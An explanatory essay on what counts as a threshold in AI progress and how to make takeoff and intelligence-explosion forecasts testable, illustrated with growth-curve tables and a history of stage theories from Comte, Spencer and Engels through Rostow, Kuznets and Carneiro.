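# Thresholds in AI progress and how to test a takeoff forecast

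## What a threshold is and what makes a forecast testable

A threshold is a value of one quantity at which the behaviour of another changes sharply or changes in kind. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on one. In these forecasts, a *control quantity* grows gradually. It may be the computing power that goes into AI models ("compute"), the size of the models, or the amount of research that AI systems do on their own successors. The forecaster claims that once this quantity reaches some value, further growth will bring a different kind of system or a different pace of progress. The change is usually called a *takeoff*. Some authors use the term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and others use it for the speed-up of progress during that passage. Social theorists, economists and mathematicians made similar claims about other subjects long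 before anyone made them about AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible threshold in AI progress. Its 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI systems already do much of the coding at the companies that build them. Better systems do more of the research, and do it faster, which produces still better systems. The paper argues that at some point this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues call that an intelligence explosion, and "a qualitative shift" from the rapid but fairly steady progress of recent years. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably getting close. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the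 threshold is further away. On his reading of the data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

To judge between them, a reader has to know which kind of threshold they mean, because people use the word for at least four different things.

### Four things called a threshold

A threshold can be a line that somebody chose, such as the pass mark in an exam. If the mark is 50, a student with 49 points fails despite knowing about as much as a student with 50, and the examiners could move the mark to 55. Many AI measurements use thresholds of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's chance of success against the length of the task. The model's *time horizon* is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation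 and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, gives about four minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. GPT-4's success rate declines gradually through that point, and a stricter pass mark of 80% would have given it a shorter horizon. Company risk ratings also use chosen thresholds. A personal blog post, *2027*, reports that OpenAI has rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement; if so, what the rating means depends on where OpenAI put the boundary.

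Other responses are steep but smooth. A badly made shower tap gives cold water over most of its range and hot water over most of the rest, and the change happens within a few degrees of rotation. It feels like a switch to the person underneath, but each position of the tap has its own temperature. A patient person can find a lukewarm setting, and turning the tap back restores the earlier temperature. The sharp change is real, unlike the one at the pass mark, but someone who measures in fine enough steps will find the values in between.

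At a tipping point, a stable state disappears and the system moves to another one, where it stays even after the push is gone. A light switch works this way. Under slow, light pressure the lever gives a little, and it springs back to "off" if the finger lets go. At a certain pressure, the lever can no longer rest at "off" and snaps to "on", with no resting position in between. It stays there when the finger is removed because "on" is now a resting position too.

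In the last sense, a threshold is the point at which a feedback loop becomes self-sustaining. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains AI research loops using the example of a microphone too near its own loudspeaker. Sound enters the microphone, comes out of the loudspeaker louder, and enters the microphone again. The threshold is reached when each trip returns 100% of the loudness of the one before. If each trip returns 90%, the echoes add up (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) to ten times the original sound, and they fade when the person on stage stops talking. If the volume is turned up slightly, so that each trip returns 110%, a cough grows into a howl that stops growing only when the amplifier reaches its limit.

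Chan and colleagues and Naam seem to have this last kind in mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, says the AI loop is strong enough to sustain itself when progress accelerates even with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. In the microphone example, a loop at 90% amplifies the sound tenfold but is still below the threshold. So evidence that AI speeds up AI research, even by a lot, shows that a loop exists but not whether it has passed the threshold.

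Each kind of threshold also needs its own check. One can check a suspected pass mark by moving it, and a steep response by measuring in finer steps. For a tipping point, one can turn the control quantity back and see whether the old behaviour returns at the same setting. For a feedback loop, one can hold the outside inputs fixed and see whether growth still speeds up. That last check is hard to run on AI. As Chan and colleagues note, compute and software progress grew together over the period the data cover, so it is difficult to say how much of the progress would have happened without the extra compute.

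### Four growth curves that start out alike

Very different kinds of growth can give nearly the same numbers for a while, so watching the curve isn't enough to tell them apart during that time. The table shows an imaginary score that starts at 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve | One-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 112 | 111 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
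| 3 | 140 | 143 | 137 | 140 |
| 5 | 176 | 200 | 161 | 176 |
| 6 | 197 | 250 | 172 | 613 |
| 8 | 248 | 500 | 192 | 769 |
| 9 | 277 | 1,000 | 200 | 861 |
| 10 | 311 | no value | 208 | 965 |

The exponential score grows by 12% every year, so its doubling time never changes. The hyperbolic score's doubling time keeps shrinking. It takes five years to go from 100 to 200, another two and a half years to reach 400, and another fifteen months to reach 800, and the formula gives infinity at year 10. The S-curve flattens towards a ceiling of 250. The score in the last column also grows by 12% a year, but in year 6 it gains an extra ten years' worth of growth all at once.

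Every column shows 125 at year 2. At year 3 the values range from 137 to 143, a difference that a modest measurement error would hide. The S-curve is steepest at about year 2, so its growth has already begun to slow while nobody could tell it from the others. The last column matches the exponential exactly until the jump, so nobody could predict the jump from earlier data, however much they had.

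The "no value" in the hyperbolic column needs careful reading because Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. People who use such a curve usually think that it will stop fitting before then, when some resource runs out, but that it may still be the best description of growth up to that point. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, so a shrinking doubling time is weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it looks.

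METR's time horizons are a current example of the problem. METR fitted an exponential to them and found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. Their curve puts the point of steepest growth in June 2025, already in the past. By one measure of error it fits far better than METR's (about 27 against 340), but they acknowledge that this is weak evidence that theirs is better. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the raw horizons, where the few largest values dominate, and the comparison scored both curves on those same errors. METR had minimised proportional errors. The comparison also didn't test either curve on models outside the data.

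Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. Their second model, which is more useful, treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it, so measurements of newer models can in principle distinguish the two.

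Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, or sigmoid, but calls this an annoying talking point. He is right that it is a weak reply to a takeoff forecast, because without a date or a ceiling it is compatible both with AI levelling off next year and with AI levelling off far above human ability.

### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

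The hyperbolic score doubles between year 8 and year 9. This growth is fast, but it isn't a jump, and anyone who had fitted the right curve at year 5 would have expected it. The score in the last column does jump in year 6, because it departs from the trend of all the earlier years.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such breaks in years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure well above the level expected from past progress, and its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. The jump in the table is a ten-year discontinuity. Large discontinuities are rare, but they do happen. AI Impacts' search through the history of technology, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated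 in 2020), found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones.

The yardstick has a weakness, because someone has to choose the old trend, and AI Impacts says openly that it does this by judgement. In the table, an analyst who had settled on 12% growth would not expect a score of 1,000 until after year 20. The hyperbolic score reaches 1,000 in year 9, so that analyst would report a discontinuity of about eleven years, while a colleague who had fitted a hyperbola would report none. A forecast of "discontinuous" progress therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the measure and the trend.

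*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, an essay defending the continuous view, begins its list of corrections with the common confusion between speed and continuity. It uses "continuous" to mean roughly in line with past trends, and such progress can still be very fast. The distinction matters in practice because, according to *Continuity Assumptions*, people overseeing a continuous process can notice that some critical measure is getting steeper and slow down or stop, whereas after a true jump it is usually too late. This seems right, but overseers get that warning only if they measure often enough. If they checked the hyperbolic score once a year, they would see 500, then 1,000, and would get no third reading.

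### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast is testable if it rules out some observable outcome by a stated date and people who hold a rival view expect that outcome. For example, a forecaster who says that next year's AI models will beat this year's on standard tests has ruled out a decline, but almost nobody expects one, so the forecaster earns no credit for being right.

No possible observation counts against the claim that AI will take off once it is general enough. The claim has no date, and it gives no way to tell how general AI must be other than waiting for the takeoff. If none has come, its defenders can always answer that AI was not yet general enough.

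A version that could fail might be that before the end of 2028 there will be a twelve-month period in which the best score on a named capabilities index rises at least five times as fast as it did on average from 2024 to 2026. The index would give each model one score, fitted from its results on many tests. The forecast would be false if the index kept to roughly its earlier pace through 2028, as people who expect steady progress think it will, and anyone could check the result in January 2029. A full takeoff forecast has to specify much more, starting with its mechanism, partly because a sudden, large increase in compute might produce the same rise without a feedback loop.

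Many public statements don't meet even the minimum. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" but did not indicate what the world would look like if it had not. *'I was seriously wrong'* cites Croxton (2026), whose headline reports experts warning that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Because of the word "may", the warning would not be wrong even if nothing arrived. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does better with the title of its November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). This is a prediction with a date, but scoring it requires a definition of "intelligence explosion".

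Careful researchers acknowledge this last difficulty. Chan and colleagues say in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one is "tricky" and a task for future work. Tadepalli finds no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Chan and colleagues do estimate that, if past returns to research effort held and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A steady-progress view would rule that out, so the two sides do disagree. But the year and a half begins only at full automation, and unless the two sides agree beforehand how they will recognise it, a missing speed-up can always be explained by saying that full automation has not yet happened.

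More than one side also has to be able to check the observations. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores rose as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty", to AI help with writing code. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can use the estimate but cannot check the part that matters most. In any case, the pace might double either in a loop that amplifies progress without sustaining itself or in one that is about to cross the threshold.

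A testable forecast can fail quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reviews predictions for 2026 that they made on 14 January of that year, when the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours. By the following month, the predictions about software engineering looked much too cautious. The miss is informative because the predictions had a date and a measure. It shows that progress was faster than the researcher had expected, which a steeper exponential would explain as well as a threshold would.

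## Comte, Spencer and Engels on growth and stages, 1822–1900

Takeoff forecasts often combine two ideas that were common in nineteenth-century social theory. One is that history moves through developmental stages, periods marked off by features that appear in a fixed order. The other is that steady growth in some quantity eventually produces a new kind of thing. Both ideas had famous supporters, and good critics challenged them quite early.

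### A fixed order of stages

The French philosopher Auguste Comte, a founder of sociology, arrived at his law of three stages in 1822, when he was 24. His aim was political. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*, he called his essay that year *Plan for the Scientific Work Necessary to Reorganize Society*, and it included scientists only as people who would help with the reorganising. He defended the law at length in the six-volume *Cours de philosophie positive* (1830–1842).

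Comte applies his stages first to knowledge. In *Positive Philosophy*, the English version of the *Cours*, he claims that each branch of knowledge passes through a theological, a metaphysical and a positive (or scientific) stage. Theological thinkers explain events by the will of gods or spirits, and metaphysical thinkers explain them by abstract forces or essences. Positive thinkers stop looking for hidden causes and ask which events regularly follow which. Suppose all three want to know why opium sends people to sleep. The first says that a god wills it. The second says that opium has a "dormitive virtue", the answer a pompous medical student gives in one of Molière's plays. The third measures how much opium it takes and how long the patient sleeps.

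Comte divided the theological stage into fetichism (the belief that objects are alive), polytheism and monotheism. He linked the theological stage to a military society and the positive stage to an industrial one, so he expected a change in how people think to bring a change in how they live.

Comte thought the order was fixed because of how the mind works. People can't observe usefully without a theory to guide them, he argued, and they can't build a sound theory without observations. Belief in gods gives them a first theory, because they can imagine gods without any evidence, by supposing that nature has a will like their own. Observations then accumulate and begin to undermine that theory. But the step from gods to scientific laws is too big to take at once, so thinkers first replace the gods with abstractions such as "Nature", and later discard those too. Comte therefore called the first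 stage the necessary starting point, the second a mere transition and the third final.

Comte thought that the sciences with the simplest subjects reached the positive stage first, so astronomy led, physics, chemistry and biology followed, and the study of society came last. He listed boredom, the length of human life and population density among the things that set the pace. He thought that crowding speeds up progress because it creates new needs and difficulties. Density is the nearest he came to a control quantity, but he let it affect only the speed of the passage between stages. His law gives an order and some account of a mechanism, but no threshold, such as a density at which one stage gives way to the next.

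Comte's law of three stages could in principle fail if some science moved directly from theological explanations to scientific laws, without a metaphysical stage in between. It is unlikely to fail this test because its categories are so loose. Nearly every science has used some abstract notion before it matured, and a determined defender can call that notion metaphysical. Comte's claim that the third stage is final is weaker, because it concerns a future about which he had no observations.

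John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, examined this kind of reasoning in Book VI of *A System of Logic* (1843). He admired Comte and credited him alone with a systematic attempt to study society through its history, but thought his predictions much inferior to his account of the past. Mill objected to treating a regular order found in history as a law of nature. He called such a regularity an *empirical law*, meaning that people have observed that it holds but don't know why. It will hold only while its causes stay the same, and someone who doesn't know the causes cannot tell when they have changed. Until a theorist has derived the regularity from the laws of human nature and people's circumstances, it is a safe guide only to cases very close to those already observed.

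A child's growth illustrates his point. A parent who measures a child on every birthday from four to ten may find growth of about six centimetres a year. That rate predicts the child's height well at eleven but very badly at thirty. Taking more measurements between four and ten wouldn't have helped much. Someone who knew how bones grow, and when they stop, could have warned the parent at the start that the rate wouldn't last.

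Comte had partly anticipated the objection. By Mill's own account, Comte wanted theorists to draw their generalisations from history and then verify them by deduction from human nature. Mill disputed only whether all of social science had to work in that order, and thought some questions were better tackled by starting from causes. He even accepted the three stages as well supported, because the historical record and the argument about the mind agreed. That seems too generous, because the argument about the mind explains fairly well why people began with gods, but not under what conditions they would give them up or why nothing should come after science. Comte was also badly placed to supply the causes that Mill asked for, since he held that explanation rests on lawful succession and that nobody can observe causes.

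### Growth in size as the mechanism

Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher of the next generation, eventually named a quantity whose growth drives progress, though he began without one. In *Progress* (1857), he complained that people judge progress by its benefits, such as more goods or more freedom, when they should look at the structural changes that produce those benefits. His model was the embryo, which starts as a uniform substance. Two parts of it become different, and each divides into further unlike parts, until there is an animal with organs. Spencer called this a passage from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous and declared it the law of all progress, including that of the solar system, the Earth, governments, languages and the arts.

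Spencer kept his law of all progress unchanged even where he conceded that the evidence was inconclusive. He accepted that the fossil record was too patchy to show whether later animals were more heterogeneous than earlier ones, and left the question open out of respect for the biologist Thomas Huxley, who considered it unsettled. A later footnote reports that new fossils had changed Huxley's mind. For humans, Spencer argued that Europeans were more heterogeneous than Aboriginal Australians because their legs differed more in size from their arms. This was racial ranking in technical language, and he could do it because he had no agreed way to measure heterogeneity and could count any difference that put Europeans ahead as evidence.

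In the essay, Spencer argued that the change happens because every cause has more than one effect, so differences multiply. In *First Principles* (1862), he added that a uniform mass cannot stay uniform, because its parts are exposed to different conditions. The outside of a hot ball, for example, cools before the inside. Neither argument explains much about societies in particular. He covered those in *The Principles of Sociology*, published in parts from 1876 to 1896, where he emphasized growth in mass, meaning mainly the number of people.

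In rough outline, the mechanism starts with a band of a few dozen people, where nearly everyone hunts, makes tools and fights, and people can settle most things face to face. A larger group can't coordinate like that, so somebody takes command in war and, if wars are frequent, keeps it in peacetime. Other people specialise in farming, crafts or trade, and as the parts of the group become less alike, they depend more on one another's products. A band can survive losing a few hunters, but a city would be ruined if it were cut off from its farmers.

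Spencer compared all this to a growing animal. Industry corresponds to the organs that feed the body, trade and roads to the blood vessels, and government to the nerves. He was more careful with the comparison than his reputation suggests, noting that the members of a society are physically separate and that, unlike an animal, a society has no single place where feeling occurs. Because only the individual members feel anything, he concluded that a society exists for their benefit. The comparison mostly helps a reader picture the change and can't show that societies actually behave that way. For evidence, Spencer relied on a very large collection of reports about particular peoples.

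Spencer sorted those peoples into classes by how many times smaller groups had combined. A *simple* society is a single working group that isn't subject to any other. A *compound* society joins several simple groups under a chief who ranks above their own chiefs. A *doubly compound* society joins several compound groups under one government, and Spencer added a *trebly compound* class for cases like the Roman Empire and Great Britain. He claimed that societies pass through these classes in order, and that no great society forms directly out of the smallest groups. This claim improves on Comte's because evidence could more easily refute it. Historians know roughly what an empire formed directly from independent villages would look like, and finding one would prove Spencer wrong.

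Spencer specifies a control quantity, a direction and an order that could turn out wrong, but he doesn't specify amounts. He never says how many people a society can have before it needs a permanent chief, and he doesn't count occupations or offices in a way that would let anyone plot structure against size. Without such a plot, it is impossible to tell whether structure grows smoothly with population or in bursts at certain sizes. His classes don't settle this, because they are based on levels of government, and a compound society can have fewer people than a large simple one. Structure may also affect size, since a better-organised society can feed and defend more people, so even a strong correlation between the two wouldn't show which causes the other.

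### Quantity into quality

Spencer's differentiation is gradual, and the idea of a leap comes instead from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. In *Science of Logic* (1812–16), he argues that a thing's quantity can change within a certain range without changing its quality. At a certain point, further change in quantity alters the quality too, producing a new thing with its own range. He called the series of such points a *nodal line*. Hegel scorned attempts to explain a change by calling it gradual, because he thought only the quantity changed gradually. *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997) quotes his best-known illustration, that cooling water doesn't harden little by little.

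Hegel also argued on logical grounds that a change of quality must be instantaneous. McTaggart's *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic* (1910) rejects most of Hegel's treatment of the subject but restates this argument with approval. At any moment a thing either has a given quality or lacks it, so it is never halfway through losing it. But this reasoning applies to every quality, even baldness. If someone pulls out a man's hairs one by one, the loss of a single hair must make him bald, although nothing special happens to his scalp at that moment. That threshold is a convention, like the pass mark in an exam. McTaggart himself saw that water is different. It freezes and boils at temperatures that people didn't choose, although they chose to label them 32 and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. One has to examine the thing itself to tell which kind of threshold it has, because the logical argument applies equally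 to both.

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned the nodal line from Hegel's logic into a law of nature and society. Eugen Dühring, a lecturer in Berlin, had mocked Marx for supposedly arguing that a large enough sum of money becomes capital because quantity turns into quality. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels answered that Dühring had the argument backwards. Marx started from wages and hours. Suppose that each worker earns his own keep in eight hours and works four more for the employer. An employer with two workers collects eight hours' worth of labour a day, which lets him live exactly as well as one of them. To live twice as well and reinvest half of what he collects, he needs 32 hours' worth, and so eight workers. Marx remarked only after this calculation that it was another instance of Hegel's law.

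This is a fair defence of Marx, but the threshold comes from the arithmetic, and the law only describes it afterwards. The threshold also seems to depend on a chosen standard of living. If an employer had to live three times as well before he counted as a capitalist, again reinvesting half, he would need twelve workers instead of eight.

Engels's standard example is water, which freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C. For boiling, the control quantity is temperature. People already knew the threshold value from thermometer measurements, and they could not have derived it from Hegel. Engels specified that these values hold under normal pressure, which was necessary because pressure also changes the threshold. High in the mountains, water boils well below 100 °C. With the pressure stated, the claim is highly testable, since a single reading from a good thermometer could refute it.

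Even here, whether the change looks like a leap depends on which quantity it is plotted against. Water turns to steam abruptly as the temperature rises, but gradually as heat is supplied. Turning a kettleful of boiling water into steam takes more than five times as much heat as bringing it from freezing point to the boil, and the temperature stays at about 100 °C while the water boils away. McTaggart also uses the kettle to point out that a whole can change gradually even if each part of it changes suddenly.

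Engels took his last example from Napoleon, who had fought the Mamelukes, the cavalry of Egypt's ruling caste. The Mamelukes were superb individual horsemen without discipline, and the French were poor riders who had been drilled. The last column below is calculated from Napoleon's figures.

| Mamelukes | French | Result, according to Napoleon | Frenchmen one Mameluke was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
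| 2 | 3 | Mamelukes more than a match | more than 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | equal | 1 |
| 300 | 300 | French generally won | less than 1 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | French always won | less than 0.67 |

The control quantity is the size of the force, and Engels offers a sensible mechanism, which is that discipline works through closed ranks and planned movements, and these need a certain number of men. But the figures show no jump. They are consistent with a Mameluke's worth relative to a Frenchman's falling smoothly as the forces grow, and a ratio that falls smoothly from above 1 to below 1 must equal 1 at some point. Napoleon, looking back on his campaign, put that point at 100 men. The numbers are suspiciously round, and Engels cites no list of fights behind them. Nobody had named the value in advance, so the fights could not have proved it wrong. If 300 Frenchmen had regularly lost to 300 Mamelukes,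 Engels could have replied that the necessary minimum was higher, because he says only that there had to be "a definite minimum number". To make the claim testable, he would have had to name the number for two armies that had not yet met.

Apparently nothing could count against the general law as Hegel stated it. If a thing grows and its quality stays the same, it is still within its range, and if its quality changes, it has reached a node. The claim that AI will take off once it is general enough has the same gap. In *Dialectics of Nature*, a manuscript he left unfinished, Engels gives a version that does rule something out. He holds that no qualitative change can occur without adding or removing matter or motion, by which he means energy. But this version doesn't imply that change happens in leaps, since it would be equally true if everything changed smoothly.

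Engels also did not look for exceptions to his law. Chemists already knew of isomers, substances made of the same atoms in the same numbers but with different properties. These seem at first to differ in quality without differing in quantity. Engels counts them as further support for the law, arguing that the number of atoms determines how many arrangements are possible. That is true, but two isomers have the same number of atoms, so a chemist has to look at the arrangement to explain why they differ.

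Engels's chemical examples are better evidence for regularity than for leaps. In one series of acids, each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the one before, and he lists the boiling points of the first five as 100, 118, 140, 162 and 175 °C. The steps are 18, 22, 22 and 13 degrees. Engels counts every member as a new quality, yet he also notes, correctly, that chemists can predict the properties of the next unknown member with fair certainty. They can do this because the series is fairly even and the next member is close to the known ones, which are the conditions under which Mill allowed people to rely on an empirical law. Engels also cites Dmitri Mendeleev's prediction of an unknown element, which a French chemist found a few years later and called gallium. Engels calls the prediction an unconscious use of Hegel's law, but Mendeleev had a table that showed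 which properties recur at which atomic weights, and he inferred the new element from a gap in it. The bare statement that quantity turns into quality is reasonable advice to look for thresholds, but it would not have given him the element's weight or properties.

### Trends, laws and a defence of Spencer

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most influential later version of Mill's worry in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and he included Mill among his targets. He distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met and rule out some events, from trends, which are facts about a particular place and period. A country's population may have grown for three centuries and still fall in the next decade, because the growth lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper thought that believers in laws of history kept forgetting those conditions, or couldn't imagine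 them changing.

He also denied that watching one unique process could establish a law of its development. Someone who had carefully studied one caterpillar, and had never seen or heard of another, would have no grounds for predicting that it would become a butterfly. As with the one-off jump in the imaginary score, the earlier measurements show no sign of the change. If human history is a single process of this kind, then Comte's final stage is a guess.

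A defender of Spencer can reply that hundreds of societies have grown, some with almost no contact with the others, so there is more than one case to study. The defender can then make a conditional claim, that when a society's population grows, its parts become less alike. Popper's argument allows for such a claim. He accepted that there could be a genuine law of the form "whenever these conditions hold, there will be a trend of this kind", provided that somebody states the conditions and tests them on other cases.

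The reply helps Comte less. His defenders can count astronomy, physics and chemistry as separate cases, but those sciences grew up largely in the same few countries and constantly borrowed from one another, so they are closer to one case than to three. The reply doesn't help Engels, because more cases can't strengthen a law that fits every outcome. It seems right for Spencer, if someone decides how to measure size and differentiation before looking at the societies, as the anthropologist Robert Carneiro later tried to do. A large society with hardly any division of labour would then count against Spencer.

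## Economic take-off and the size of societies, 1957–2021

In the decades after the Second World War, economists and anthropologists quantified the kind of claim that Comte and Spencer had left vague. Critics could then check the claims, and several held up poorly.

### Rostow's take-off

W. W. Rostow, an American economic historian, borrowed the word "take-off" from aviation to describe how a poor country starts to grow and then keeps growing. AI forecasters later adopted the word, and some define an AI takeoff by how fast the world economy doubles. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), Rostow placed every society in one of five stages. A traditional society has no modern science, which puts a low limit on what each worker can produce. In the next stage, the preconditions for take-off, it acquires things like better farming, roads, banks and a government that wants growth. The third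 stage, the take-off itself, lasts two or three decades. In the drive to maturity, modern methods spread from a few industries to most of the economy, and in the age of high mass-consumption, ordinary families buy cars and refrigerators.

*Historical growth modelling* quotes Rostow's first definition of a take-off, from 1952, as an increase in the volume and productivity of investment "such that a sustained increase in per capita real income results". By this definition a take-off cannot fail, because a country that invests more but stops growing after ten years never had one. People therefore have to wait a long time to learn whether a take-off has happened.

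By 1960 Rostow had three conditions for take-off. Productive investment had to rise from about 5% of national income or less to over 10%. One or more substantial manufacturing industries had to grow fast. And the country needed a political and social framework that would exploit the new opportunities and keep growth going. He called the industries that pulled the rest of the economy along *leading sectors*. He also gave approximate dates for each take-off. Cotton textiles led Britain's (1783–1802), and railways led those of the United States (1843–1860) and Germany (1850–1873). Japan's ran from 1878 to 1900. He dated the take-offs of India and China from 1952, though nobody could yet know the result when he wrote.

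The investment figures follow from Rostow's assumption that it takes about 3.5 units of new capital to raise yearly output by one unit. A country that invests 5% of its income then grows by about 1.4% a year. If its population grows by 1.3% a year, output per person would take more than 500 years to double. With the same population growth, investing 10% would raise total growth to about 2.9% a year and double output per person in about 45 years.

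In this calculation, each extra percentage point of investment adds the same 0.3 points of growth, so growth does not jump when investment reaches 10%. Rostow attributed the suddenness of take-off to a feedback loop. Profits from a leading sector pay for more investment, and the sector buys coal, iron and machines from other industries, which expand in turn. A strong enough loop would make growth self-sustaining, but his only measure of its strength was the rise in investment.

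### What Kuznets asked of a stage

The most useful criticism appeared in a conference volume that Rostow edited. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, regretted in *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963) that Rostow hadn't spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds. He then set out what a theory about a stage needs before anyone can test it. The stage must have observable, measurable features that all the countries in question share, and the combination of features must be unique to that stage. The theorist must also say what in the previous stage brings this one on, what in this one brings it to an end, and which countries the theory applies to.

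Puberty would pass this test fairly well. Doctors can observe its signs, and no other period of life combines them. Hormones start it and eventually stop the bones growing, and all healthy humans go through it. Rostow's take-off does less well. His third condition requires a framework that keeps growth going, so it describes the result the theory was supposed to explain. The boundary between the preconditions and the take-off is also blurred, because better farming and new railways can belong to either.

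In Rostow's theory, investment doubles as a share of income during a take-off of two or three decades. If new capital is as productive as before, growth in total output should double too. Kuznets checked both predictions in the countries for which economists had estimates, and neither held. Investment shares generally rose slowly, over longer periods than Rostow's take-offs, and growth in total output did not double in any dated take-off. In Britain, according to the estimates available at the time, investment did not reach a tenth of national income until the railway age, several decades after 1802.

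The early figures were rough, and estimating the years between a few well-documented ones makes any change look smoother than it was. But Rostow had no better figures that showed a jump.

Rostow replied that economists should look for the take-off in the particular industries where new technology arrives, rather than in national totals. An industry that makes up 2% of output and grows by 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth. This is a fair point about measurement, but it abandons part of his own definition of the take-off, which relied on a national total. Almost every growing economy has some fast-growing industry, so without the investment test he needed another way to tell in advance which fast-growing industries would raise growth across the whole economy. Argentina shows the difficulty. Rostow dated its take-off from 1935, yet its economy later stagnated for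 long periods, which shouldn't happen once growth has become a country's normal condition.

Ranis and Fei (1961) came closer to an observable threshold. They modelled the take-off of a poor country with more farm workers than its farms need. Factories can hire the surplus workers at a low, steady wage, because food production doesn't fall when they leave. Once the surplus is gone, each further departure reduces food production, and wages start to climb. An economist could search wage records for that point without first deciding when the take-off began.

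Kuznets attributed modern growth to a growing stock of scientific knowledge and to institutions able to use it. In his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth* (1973), he listed testable features of growth but conceded that the basic factors behind them "can only be glimpsed and conjectured". Stage theories survived his criticism. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited* proposes an updated one that starts from Rostow's.

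### How large a village can grow

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro returned to the law that Engels had defended against Dühring. In *The transition from quantity to quality* (2000), he argued that the structure of a society changes in kind when some quantity, usually population, reaches a threshold. He thought his colleagues had neglected this mechanism.

In *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*, Johnson attributed larger groups' need for new structures to problems of communication. Six people who must agree form 15 pairs who might disagree, and twelve people form 66. Johnson called the resulting strain *scalar stress*. A group can relieve it by splitting up, by letting a few people decide for the rest, or by grouping its members into larger units. For example, twelve adults who make decisions as four families form only six pairs. This complicates any threshold stated in numbers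 of people, because the strain depends on how many units have to agree.

Carneiro's 1967 evidence included 46 single-community societies, and the larger ones had more organisation. That correlation doesn't by itself show a threshold. Dunbar (2022), in *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, looked for one in Carneiro's data on 60 institutions in 44 societies, using a clustering method that sorted the societies into three groups.

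| Average community size | Average number of institutions |
|---|---|
| 92 | 10 |
| 471 | 35 |
| 1,213 | 41 |

Dunbar puts one break at about 300 people and another at about 1,000. The averages alone don't establish either. The method will divide data into groups whether or not there are gaps between them, and a smooth curve that rises steeply and then flattens could give the same three averages. The kinds of institution are better evidence, because societies in the smallest group had only trade and basic organisational institutions, while those in the other two also had formal economic, administrative and judicial ones. But the data come from different societies and don't follow any one village as it grows past 300. A model in *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* predicts that an independent village will have at most 150 people before it splits or develops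 a hierarchy. That is half of Dunbar's lower figure, so data on villages of 200 or 250 people could help decide between the two.

The Cheyenne and other peoples of the American Plains come closer to an experiment. For much of the year they lived in small bands with informal leaders. In summer the bands camped together for the buffalo hunt, and warrior societies policed the camp until the bands dispersed. The same people crossed the suspected size threshold in both directions, and the policing started and stopped as they did, which isn't what we would expect of a tipping point. But the policing may have been a response to the hunt rather than to the size of the camp, because one impatient rider could scatter the herd.

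Carneiro's theory of how states began depends on barriers to moving away as well as on population. *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro 1977, first published in *Science* in 1970) contrasts the Amazon with coastal Peru. In the forest, a village that lost a war could move away and clear new land. In the narrow Peruvian valleys, between desert, mountains and sea, the losers had nowhere to go, so the winners absorbed them. Carneiro called this condition *circumscription*, and both deserts and neighbouring villages could cause it. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Carneiro (2024), he expected villages that were more tightly hemmed in to respond more extremely to overpopulation. *The Circumscription Theory* (Carneiro 2012) contrasts this account with theories in which villages give up their independence voluntarily because they all benefit.

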